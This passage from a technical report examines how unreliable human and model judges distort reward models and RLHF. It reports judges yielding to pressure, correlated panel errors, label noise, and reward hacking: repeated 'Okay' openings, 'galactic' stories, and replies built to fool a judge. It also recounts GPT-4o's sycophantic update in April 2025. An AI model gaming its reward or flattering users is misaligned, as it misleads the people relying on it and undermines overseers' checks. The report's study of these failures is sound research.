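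Wu reports that judges accepted the false statement more readily when their original preference was "weak", which here means that they had chosen the reply people rejected. The finding may show that judges are easier to move towards the reply people preferred, which would be a less worrying weakness.

Open pressure had a much larger effect. In another condition, the message correctly described the judge's choice, said the other reply was much better and asked the judge to reconsider. The median acceptance rate across thirteen models was 91.4%. The message always favoured the reply the judge had rejected, whichever one was better, so a judge that accepts it nine times out of ten is mostly repeating the other speaker's opinion, even though changing one's mind can be reasonable, especially on pairs where people often disagree.

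In ordinary training, a judge receives one prompt and nobody argues with its verdict, so these rates don't measure the error in a single judgement. They matter more if developers have judges debate each other, or ask a judge to check its answer while hinting at the right one.

### Why nine judges can be worth about two

If one judge has quirks, an obvious remedy is to ask several and average their scores or take a majority vote. How well this works depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of *k* judges makes errors with variance *σ*², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the panel's average error is

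*σ*² × [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] / *k*

With independent errors, *r* is zero and the variance is *σ*²/*k*. A panel with correlated errors is therefore worth

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

independent judges.

Kohli measured the correlation between the errors of nine judges from seven model families. The judges classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges.

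| Judges | Error variance left if errors are independent | Error variance left if *r* = 0.39 | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 33% | 59% | 1.7 |
| 9 | 11% | 46% | 2.2 |
| 100 | 1% | 40% | 2.5 |

Adding more judges to the panel cannot remove about 39% of the error variance, because all the judges share that part of the error. For example, if they all favour bullet points, a larger panel will favour them too.

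Because the judges' errors are correlated, unanimous agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although a developer would need the right answers to know which judge was best. Rewording the prompt barely changed the correlation, but asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.46.

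Panels whose judges make correlated errors can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for products in online shops. The panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but it outperformed each of its members. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same family and at 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Kohli found a much smaller difference, with correlations of 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them. The most similar pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Developers should therefore measure the correlation between judges rather than assume that models from different companies make different mistakes.

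Neither study tested humour or empathy, but Kohli found a correlation of 0.44 on pairwise preferences, which are closer to what training uses. On subjective questions, some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable answers that most people don't give. That doesn't explain much of Kohli's result, because the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones even on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed. Models that share errors can also outvote better judges. If the five raters of the clinical vignettes had voted on which version was clearer, the three models would have outvoted the two doctors.

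## What a reward model learns from unreliable preferences

A reward model learns only from which reply a human or model judge preferred in each comparison, and some of those choices are mistaken.

### Turning choices into scores

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the reward margin, the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*))

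Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 2.2 gives 90%. Developers fit the scores by minimising the average of this loss over all the labelled pairs:

loss = −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected))

If the model scores the chosen reply 2.2 higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.1. If it scores the rejected reply 2.2 higher, the loss is about 2.3. Confident mistakes increase the loss so much that the best margin between the two scores is finite whenever raters disagree. When a share *p* of raters choose reply A, the best margin in A's favour is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 2.2 for a 90% share.

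The loss depends only on differences between the scores of replies to the same prompt. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that scores two replies to one prompt 101 and 100, and two replies to another prompt 1 and 0. The model fits both labels equally well, although the losing reply to the first prompt scores 99 points higher than the winning reply to the second. This does no harm in DeepSeek's procedure, which compares replies to the same prompt. But a developer can't use a raw score to judge whether a joke is funny, only whether it is likely to beat another joke written for the same prompt.

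### Random flips

Suppose raters sometimes misclick and reverse a fraction *e* of the labels at random. The share of labels that favour A becomes

*p*′ = (1 − *e*)*p* + *e*(1 − *p*)

If 90% of raters really prefer A and 20% of the labels flip, A's share of the labels falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the best-fitting reward margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

| Share who prefer A | Margin | Share after 20% flips | Margin after flips |
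|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

The better-liked reply still wins in every row. Rearranging the formula shows why:

*p*′ − 0.5 = (1 − 2*e*)(*p* − 0.5)

If fewer than half the labels flip at random, the reply that most raters prefer still wins a majority, but by a smaller margin. The margin shrinks most for strong preferences, so the reward model learns less about how much better one reply is than another.

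Flips also make each label less informative. With 20% of labels flipped, A's lead in the labels shrinks to 60% of its true size, so a developer needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons (1/0.6²) to detect a narrow lead with the same confidence. With 40% flipped, the developer needs 25 times as many.

A developer who knows *e* can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a version for DPO:

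corrected loss = [(1 − *e*) × loss(recorded label) − *e* × loss(reversed label)] / (1 − 2*e*)

On average, this equals the loss under the true labels. At *e* = 0.5 the labels contain no information about the true preferences, and the denominator is zero. The correction also assumes that every pair has the same flip rate. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that disagreement in preference data is concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts. If so, a single average rate would correct too much on easy pairs and too little on hard ones, such as two good jokes.

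### A lean that looks like quality

Suppose reply A is more comforting and deserves a margin of 0.4 over reply B, but raters also favour long replies, which gives the longer reply B a bonus of 0.5. A's fitted margin is then −0.1, and each vote has a 52.5% chance of going to B. With 1,000 votes, A might still come out ahead by luck, but with 100,000, B almost certainly wins, so the extra data makes the model more likely to learn the wrong order. The votes alone don't show that B won because of its length.

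Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could create a similar bias by pushing many raters' judgements the same way. This is a hypothesis, and the paper has no data of its own. Most public evidence about strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, not from people who compare replies. The hypothesis would be worth testing on judgements of empathy, because a worn-out rater might reward quick reassurance more than usual.

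*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that more data does not remove a bias. Its short stories come from a Reddit forum where people write in response to prompts and readers vote for the stories. In 65% of the pairs first assembled, the story with more votes was also the longer one. Removing pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often left 43,827 for training. A small reward model trained on about a million pairs without balancing the lengths levelled off at 70% accuracy on balanced test pairs, below the same model trained on the much smaller balanced set. It also strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs.

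The longer stories may really have been better. By balancing the lengths, Fein and colleagues decided that length should not count, which they could not have determined from the votes.

They also found that older stories had had more time to collect votes, so they used only pairs in which the newer story had more votes. A model trained on 395,000 pairs without either precaution levelled off at 65%.

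### Wu's corrupted labels

Wu tested the effect of randomly flipped labels by training two reward models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of 160,800 preference pairs from the AI company Anthropic. Wu reversed between 10% and 50% of the training labels and left the test labels unchanged. One model, DeBERTa, had 86 million parameters and the other, Gemma, had two billion.

Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved DeBERTa's average margin, while halving Gemma's took 32.6%. DeBERTa's accuracy barely moved at first. It fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%, and reached chance only at 50%. In a similar test, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half the labels with random ones, which makes roughly a quarter of all labels wrong, and its model still scored 0.757 on a standard benchmark. With every label random, it scored 0.532, close to guessing.

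Wu interprets this as accuracy failing to reveal the damage. The algebra suggests a milder reading, because accuracy measures the order of replies, which random label flips mostly preserve. Halving every margin would not affect DeepSeek's updates, because its formula divides by the spread of the scores.

With 10% of labels reversed, DeBERTa picked a different winner from the clean model in 11% of test pairs. Its accuracy fell only slightly because about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong while about 5% went from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between training runs, but policies trained with the two models would still receive different rewards for many individual replies.

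Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more corruption, but two models are too few to establish that. The formula also implies that an ideally fitted model should lose half its margin by the time 25% of labels are reversed. Gemma's 32.6% exceeds that limit, perhaps because its scores had not fully converged after one pass through the data.

Wu infers from 63% agreement between researchers and the original annotators that 10–15% of the dataset's labels were wrong to begin with. If both groups made independent errors at the same rate, 63% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 24% of the time. With Wu's 16.3% added, about a third of all labels would have been wrong when DeBERTa's margin halved.

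Wu also found that reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact. DeBERTa changed its preferred reply in 40% of test pairs in the first case and 23% in the second. Wu concludes that errors on close pairs do far more damage than the same number of errors elsewhere.

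This result is hard to reconcile with the Bradley-Terry formula. Reversing the labels changes A's share by ten points on a pair that splits raters 55 to 45, but by ninety on a pair that splits them 95 to 5. Wu does not explain how the margins were measured, so the reason for the result is unclear. It is worth testing on other data because, if it holds, it would be a problem for humour, where many comparisons are close.

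The correlation between reward scores and reply length also rose with corruption, from 0.16 in the clean model to 0.29 with 30% of labels reversed. Random reversals can't teach a model to score long replies higher, so they probably weakened the other patterns it had learned and let its existing tendency to favour length affect the scores more. With half the labels reversed, the rank correlation between score and length was 0.39. Wu describes those scores as "ordered by length", which is rather strong for a correlation of that size.

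Finally, Wu used the reward models for best-of-*n* selection. Another language model wrote 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, each corrupted reward model chose the reply it scored highest for each prompt, and the clean reward model scored the chosen replies. Selecting with the clean model raised the score by 0.335, while selecting with the model trained on half-reversed labels left it about the same.

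Every corrupted model still gave its chosen reply a higher score when it had more replies to choose from. This would happen even if the scores were random, because the highest of 64 random draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. A rising proxy reward is therefore not evidence that the replies improved. The test also used the clean model to judge quality, so the results show how far the corrupted models departed from the clean one, but not whether people would have liked the chosen replies.

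### Taste in writing

Wu's test labels came from the same source as the training labels. A harder test for humour and empathy is to have a reward model trained on general preferences pick the better written of two texts when neither contains an obvious error.

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese. Trained annotators scored each text from 0 to 3 for qualities such as originality and style. The researchers removed texts with factual or grammatical faults and kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better.

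They then tested four standard reward models, which output only a score, and three that write out their reasoning first.

| Reward model | English, all genres | Chinese, all genres | English, "Funny" |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 62.6% | 55.6% | 64.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 53.1% | 52.0% | 52.2% |
| AceMath-7B | 46.8% | 53.5% | 55.1% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 46.8% | 51.2% | 55.1% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B (reasons first) | 56.8% | 50.3% | 54.4% |
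| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B (reasons first) | 62.5% | 62.6% | 59.0% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B (reasons first) | 81.8% | 73.3% | 72.9% |

The standard models averaged 52.7% over both languages, little better than guessing. The paper contrasts this with 81.8% for models that reason first, but that is the best reasoning model's score in English, and the three reasoning models averaged about 65%. The choice of standard models may also explain some of their low scores, because one of them, AceMath, was built to judge mathematics. AceMath's English results are identical to Skywork-Gemma's in every genre, which looks like a copying error.

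If the 81.8% score doesn't depend on some unnoticed cue, the labels contain plenty of signal that the other models missed, so noise can't explain scores near 50%. Length could be such a cue. The researchers describe the pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts varied about three times as much in length as the rejected ones.

Reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since another seven-billion-parameter model that reasons first scored only 56.8%, and OpenAI's o3, which also reasons first, scored 48.1% in English. General-purpose model judges averaged 53.9%. Even the best reward model did worse on the "Funny" genre than on English writing overall. That genre is largely internet slang, fan fiction and gaming culture, so the result may not generalise to other kinds of joke.

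Fein and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on their Reddit stories by training the same base models with and without reasoning. Their best reward models matched readers' votes on 78% of test pairs, and adding reasoning lowered accuracy to 72%. The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%. A standard reward model can evidently learn a good deal about an audience's taste when that audience supplies its training labels.

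The reward model's accuracy did not carry over well to other writing. Fein and colleagues had two versions of GPT-4 write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and their reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. Readers preferred the story it ranked best only 56.4% of the time. The readers may have disagreed with each other so much that no predictor could have done much better. On five other sets of writing comparisons, the model scored between 47% and 67%, and four of the five results were close to chance.

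### One score for divided raters

A Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score for all raters, whatever the reason for their disagreement. If 60% of raters always prefer comfort and 40% always prefer practical advice, the best-fitting margin between the two scores is 0.41 in favour of comfort. The margin would be the same if every rater chose comfort 60% of the time. In an evenly divided group it would be zero. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers formal replies and another who prefers casual ones. Their choices cancel out, so the shared score reflects neither person's taste.

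Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured how common such divisions are in two datasets with several ratings for each pair. Raters clearly disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers attributed most of the disagreement to factors such as length, format, personal taste and unclear prompts. Errors in the replies contributed to the disagreement in only 14% of the divided MultiPref pairs they examined and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

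Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, show why it helps to separate mistakes from disagreement. They compared the human preference labels in HH-RLHF with the choices of eight highly ranked reward models. For about 26% of pairs, at most three of the eight models agreed with the label. Because the models may share biases, three people judged a sample of the pairs again. Where a majority of the three agreed with all eight models against the label, the researchers attributed 64% of cases to simple mislabelling. In one such case, someone asked for date ideas other than board games, and the original annotator preferred a reply that suggested board games. Where the three people disagreed with each other, mislabelling accounted for only 2% of cases.

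Reward models' scores hardly reflect these divisions among raters. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 to predict raters' scores on a five-point scale. The model's scores for two replies differed by an average of 1.57 when raters agreed and 1.34 when some strongly preferred one reply and others strongly preferred the other.

Their alternative is a distributional reward model, which gives each reply an average score and a variance. A reply that some people love and others hate should get a high variance. They trained it on every rater's answer instead of the majority's, and distinguished strong preferences, slight preferences and ties.

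On MultiPref, this model chose the preferred reply about as often as a standard one (66.4% against 66.3%) but was better at identifying divided pairs. Given one divided pair and one on which raters agreed, it identified the divided pair 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the standard model, which is slightly worse than guessing. The improvement is modest, and MultiPref needed four ratings for every pair. A high variance also doesn't show who prefers which reply, so a developer can use it to set a divisive pair aside or ask for more ratings, but not to please both groups.

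### Smaller margins for contested pairs

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried a cheaper remedy. They asked a language model to judge each training pair ten times and used the split to estimate how contested the choice was. Their loss subtracts an extra term, *m*:

loss = −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected) − *m*)

If all ten judgements agree, *m* is 1 and the reward model has to score the two replies further apart. An eight-to-two split gives 0.6, and an even split gives 0, which makes the loss the ordinary one.

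The researchers tested this on 150 pairs of replies. Three people estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each reply, and their average estimate was compared with the reward model's prediction. For prompts with several good answers, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63. For the 34 such prompts from datasets the model had not trained on, it rose from 0.25 to 0.38, but with so few prompts the gain could be due to chance.

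The method requires no additional human ratings, but all ten judgements share one model's biases. The loss may therefore use the widest margin for a pair on which real readers would be evenly split.

### A score for each person

Personal reward models are trained to predict what each individual will prefer. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two scoring functions for everyone but weights them differently for each person. The weights start at values that suit people in general, and a small amount of personal feedback then adjusts them. The model can therefore learn someone's preferences from far fewer choices than if it started from scratch.

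Cai and colleagues compared their method with a single pooled model and several other personal models. On PRISM, with about six conversations per person split between training and testing, the pooled model scored 64.4%. The personal models scored between 61.5% and 65.3%, and theirs scored highest. On summaries of Reddit posts, where people in the training group supplied 100 comparisons each and new users supplied 50, the pooled model scored 67.8% and theirs scored 69.6%.

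Accuracy was only about 38% on the tenth of PRISM users for whom the model did worst. Some of this must be luck, because each person supplied few test comparisons, so the low score is not clear evidence that the model fails people with unusual tastes. If each person had supplied ten comparisons, for example, a model that was 65% accurate for everyone would still score about 37% on the lowest-scoring tenth.

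Xu and colleagues added unlabelled replies to each person's choices. Their model predicted which of those replies the person would like, and they trained it on its most confident predictions. They tested it on 38 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots.

| Model | 25 comparisons per person | New users, 12 comparisons each |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 80.3% | 76.9% |
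| One pooled model | 80.3% | 78.1% |
| Cai and colleagues' personal model | 80.7% | 77.2% |
| Xu and colleagues' personal model | 83.0% | 81.0% |

The advantage over the pooled model is nearly three points, or roughly 16 of the 571 test comparisons. Two other personal methods scored below 65%, but they used much older and smaller language models, so their results are weak evidence about personalisation. On the Reddit summaries, Xu and colleagues report a larger gain, from 63.2% to 70.7% with 100 comparisons per person. Most of that gain comes from a weak baseline, since Cai and colleagues' pooled model had reached 67.8% with the same number of comparisons.

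The number of ratings needed per person varies widely between methods. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports 59.8% accuracy with one labelled pair per user, 72.7% with three and no further gain with four. The improvement shows that the model uses a person's history, but not that it would beat a pooled model on the same comparisons. At Lambert's estimate of one to ten dollars per human preference, 25 comparisons would cost $25 to $250 per user, so a company would probably have to rely on the choices people make while using its product. Few of those choices would involve a joke or a comforting message, and a person's taste in technical explanations may be unrelated to their sense of humour.

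Personal models do much better with simulated users. On PersonalLLM, where each artificial user follows a fixed mixture of reward models, Xu and colleagues' method scored 95.7% and the pooled model 88.8%. The methods can therefore learn individual tastes that are stable and clearly different. Real people may differ less than the simulated ones, or their choices may be too inconsistent for 25 comparisons to reveal how they differ. Asking the same users to repeat some comparisons would help distinguish these explanations.

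## What optimisation does with evaluator error

A reward model fitted to unreliable preferences gives every reply a partly wrong score, so a reply can score highly because it is good or because the error raises its score. Whether the policy still improves depends mainly on the kind of error.

### Choosing one reply out of sixteen

Best-of-*n* sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of *n* replies, is the easiest form of optimisation to work through. Suppose that

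score = quality + error

where quality and error both follow normal distributions and are unrelated. Let quality have a standard deviation of 1, and let *ρ* be the reliability of the score, meaning the share of its variance that comes from quality. The scores then have a standard deviation of 1/√*ρ*. The highest of *n* scores is on average *m*ₙ standard deviations above the mean. A share *ρ* of that lead is real quality and the rest is luck, so the chosen reply is better than an average one by

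*ρ* × *m*ₙ × 1/√*ρ* = √*ρ* × *m*ₙ

For sixteen replies, *m*ₙ is 1.77, so a perfect evaluator gains 1.77 standard deviations of quality, and one with a reliability of 0.5 gains 0.71 × 1.77, or about 1.25. A perfect evaluator could gain 1.25 with only six replies, while the unreliable one would need about a hundred to gain 1.77. But more replies always help, and the choice is never worse on average than picking a reply at random.

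The score exaggerates the improvement. In this example, the chosen reply scores 2.5 above the mean, twice the real gain. It is therefore normal for the gap between score and quality to widen during training even when the errors are harmless, so the warning sign is a fall in quality.

### Errors that reverse the gain

The calculation treats each reply's error as an independent random draw. A tired rater's errors may be like that, but a reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so its error on that text is fixed. The policy can't learn much from errors scattered over unrelated replies. But if the reward model overrates a feature that the policy can easily produce, such as an apology, each round of training makes that feature more common, whereas best-of-*n* sampling can only pick from what the policy already writes.

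Unfamiliar replies cause a related problem. Suppose raters compared only replies with one apology and replies with none, and the apology did improve the reply. A reward model could easily extend the pattern and add the same bonus for a second apology and a fifth. Early in training, the score and the quality would rise together. Later, the policy would write replies unlike any the raters had seen, and only the score would keep rising.

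Rare errors can do damage if they are very large. Suppose an evaluator scores replies perfectly, except that 1% of them trigger a fault that adds a bonus of random size, always far larger than any difference in quality. If any reply in a batch triggers the fault, the top-scoring reply is chosen for its bonus, and its quality is only average.

| Replies to choose from | Gain, perfect evaluator | Gain, normal error (reliability 0.5) | Gain, rare huge errors |
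|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 2.15 | 0.02 |

With sixteen replies, the evaluator with rare huge errors looks better than the one with ordinary noise. With 500, it is almost useless.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied this problem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for policies that training keeps close to a reference model. Developers usually measure the distance with the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every reply the same probability and grows as those probabilities move apart. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are very rare, loosening the limit on divergence lets the best policy reach any level of quality. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the reference model, even with a penalty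 on divergence. The researchers measured the extreme scores of existing reward models and found them consistent with light tails. Learnable features and unfamiliar replies are therefore the more likely causes of trouble at present, although a future source of reward could have heavier tails.

### Overoptimisation, 2022 to 2026

In the classic experiment on this subject, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained proxy reward models on its preferences, and optimised policies against the proxies. They could score the policies with the gold model at any point, so they could see when optimising against a proxy stopped helping. The gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off and fell, a pattern now known as overoptimisation. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), larger proxies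 led to higher gold scores, while policy size mattered little, though the researchers tried only two policy sizes.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the permitted KL divergence, they derive a limit on the improvement that is roughly proportional to

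√min(log *M*, *K*)

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. For a developer with few comparisons, moving further from the reference model soon brings no real benefit and may do harm. Extra data raises the limit very slowly, since increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises √log *M* by only about 40%.

To test the formula, the researchers had a gold model with 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 pairs of replies, and trained much smaller proxies on the labels. For each proxy, they found the number of replies, up to 8,192, at which best-of-*n* selection gave the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, log *M* explained 99.0%, and √*M* explained 80.3%. The first two are so close that the exact form is uncertain, but both imply steeply diminishing returns.

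Aouad and colleagues then added random noise that changed 33.6% of the labels and found the same trend, with a slightly looser fit. This agrees with the calculation for sixteen replies, in which random error slows progress without reversing it. The result doesn't show that training can withstand a bias shared by many raters, because the added noise did not favour any particular feature. All the replies also came from one unchanged model, so no policy could learn a new way to exploit the evaluator.

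A natural remedy is to collect new preferences as the policy changes, so that the reward model is trained on the kind of reply it has to score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeatedly retraining on fresh human feedback slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

### Sixty per cent "Okay"

The most detailed recent example for empathy and creative writing is *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at the health company Sword Health. In the counselling experiment, a 35-billion-parameter policy wrote the next reply in conversations between a counsellor and a patient. The reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' judgements and picked the preferred reply in about 78% of test pairs. In the story experiment, the policy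 wrote stories for the Reddit prompts in *LitBench*, and the reward model was trained on Reddit readers' votes.

Each run lasted 200 steps, and at every step the policy wrote 16 replies to each of 32 prompts. During each run, the researchers also tested the policy on outside benchmarks. For counselling they used MindEval, in which one language model plays 50 different patients and another rates each conversation from 1 to 6. For stories they used EQ-Bench, which scores them from 0 to 100.

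| Training | Counselling, best point | Counselling, final | Stories, best point | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Reward model with evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while both benchmark scores rose and then fell. The "best point" figures are slightly too high, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. Averaging over the last 50 steps avoids this, and the counselling score is still lower without the penalties (3.39) than with them (3.84).

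Repetition was the most obvious fault. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies opened with "Okay", up from almost none. Almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The reasoning that the policy wrote before each story also became repetitive, although the reward model never scored it. The share of this reasoning that named the Reddit forum that the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%.

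Opening one reply with "Okay" does no harm, so a psychologist comparing two replies has no reason to object to it. It becomes a fault only when it is repeated across many conversations, which pairwise preferences do not cover. This could explain a good part of the counselling result. MindEval's score is the average of five criteria, and about half of its fall came from the criterion for naturalness and repeated phrases, which dropped from 3.29 to 2.52. Clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54.

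Other habits would have annoyed a patient the first time they appeared. One patient said he had met his wife after her dental appointment and they had eaten ice cream together. The policy trained on the reward model alone asked, "What was she like on that first date?", and then offered to change the subject. Another patient, who had lost his temper, received a long reply ending with a list of exercises to choose from.

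### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues' remedy is to look for such habits while training is under way. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies along with their scores. It looks for faults in the replies that training is about to reinforce and can add one new penalty to a list. The fault must appear in replies to at least two prompts, and a second check rejects penalties that repeat an existing one. A smaller model then checks every new reply against the list, and the reward becomes

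reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

A penalty is removed from the list once the policy stops triggering it. The counselling run produced 20 penalties, including ones for asking several questions at once, giving an unrequested lecture on psychology, and telling a patient what he has just realised about himself. At the end of training, replies averaged more than four of these faults in the run without penalties and fewer than two in the run with them. The policy trained with penalties scored slightly lower on the reward model (0.92 against 1.00) but did better on the benchmark.

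The researchers also tried to correct the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 new pairs to the original 30,000 or so. In each new pair, the preferred reply had none of the listed faults and the rejected one had at least one. The new reward model was about as accurate on test pairs as the old one (78.6% against 78.5%), and a policy trained against it again improved and then got worse, mostly because it picked up new habits. Training on several turns of conversation with a simulated patient didn't prevent the decline either. Accuracy on existing replies is a poor guide here because the test doesn't include the new replies that a policy will learn to produce because the reward model scores them highly.

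The benchmarks also depend on language models. GLM 5.2 played the patients, rated the conversations and wrote the penalties, so the policy trained with penalties may have learned to produce what GLM rates highly. Two other models also rated the counselling conversations, though not the stories, which had only one judge. Both found gaps of similar size or larger, which makes a quirk of GLM's ratings a less likely explanation. But model judges often make the same errors, and GLM still played the patient in every conversation.

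Psychologists may also have disagreed with the benchmark. For example, it penalises replies that restate the patient's words at length before asking a question, but counsellors learn to reflect people's words back to them. Psychologists may have chosen such replies because they thought them good. The most direct test would be for psychologists to compare replies from the best point of training with those from the end, but none did. Still, 60% of replies opened with "Okay", a count that doesn't depend on a judge, and it is hard to believe that psychologists wanted this.

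### Sounding human, and being kind

A year earlier, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, ran into similar problems with a companion chatbot. They built one reward for sounding human and another for empathy.

For the first, a judge decided whether a person or a machine had written a line. The researchers initially used prompted general-purpose models as judges, and the policy's reward went up as it learned to fool them with strange replies. They saved these replies as a set of hard examples and trained two judges of their own, one that saw only the line and one that also saw the conversation before it.

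| Judge | Accuracy, ordinary test | Accuracy, hard examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.7% | 32.3% |
| Trained judge, line only | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Trained judge, with conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |

The judge that saw only the line led to severe reward hacking in training, although a developer would choose it on these figures. The hacking occurred because the policy wrote natural-sounding lines that made no sense in the conversation. Only the judge that saw the conversation was usable, despite its poor result on the hard examples. Those examples came from a policy that had exploited a different judge, so they were weak evidence of how a new policy would exploit this one.

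For empathy, Zhang and colleagues doubted that annotators could set aside their own preferences and judge on someone else's behalf. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro infer from each conversation what the user wanted and write replies of varying quality. The annotator who had worked on that conversation then checked the results. A judge trained on this material compared each of the policy's replies with a reference reply, and the policy earned a reward only if its reply won.

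The largest version of this judge was right 93.3% of the time on material like its training data, but only 69.0% of the time on replies written by another model, Kimi K2. An answer counted only if the judge chose correctly with the replies in both orders, so 69.0% is still well above guessing. But a policy's writing gradually changes during training, and its replies may come to resemble those the judge assessed less accurately. Prompted Gemini scored 92.0% on the Kimi K2 replies, but it needed instructions thousands of tokens long, which made it too slow and expensive for training.

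A language model chose the finished chatbot over its starting model in 79.9% of comparisons, but its verdicts are hard to put on a single scale of quality. It chose the starting model over an intermediate version 64.8% of the time, which would make the intermediate version the weaker of the two. Yet it chose the finished chatbot less often against the intermediate version (65.9%) than against the starting model.

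### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known case in a public product is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

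OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

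OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. Its standard tests looked good, but none measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the test and trial results over their judgement, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The trial counted users' thumbs ratings and preferences, so it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If people like agreement when they read it, a model trained to please them will do well in such a trial because it agrees too much. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but they were a better check on this error because they did not depend on users' ratings.

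OpenAI's account is an early assessment by the company responsible, and it gives no measurements. OpenAI released several changes together, so the account can't show how much the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI could find out by repeating the training without that reward. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold back a model that behaves badly, even when user trials look good.

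### How a slight lean becomes a habit

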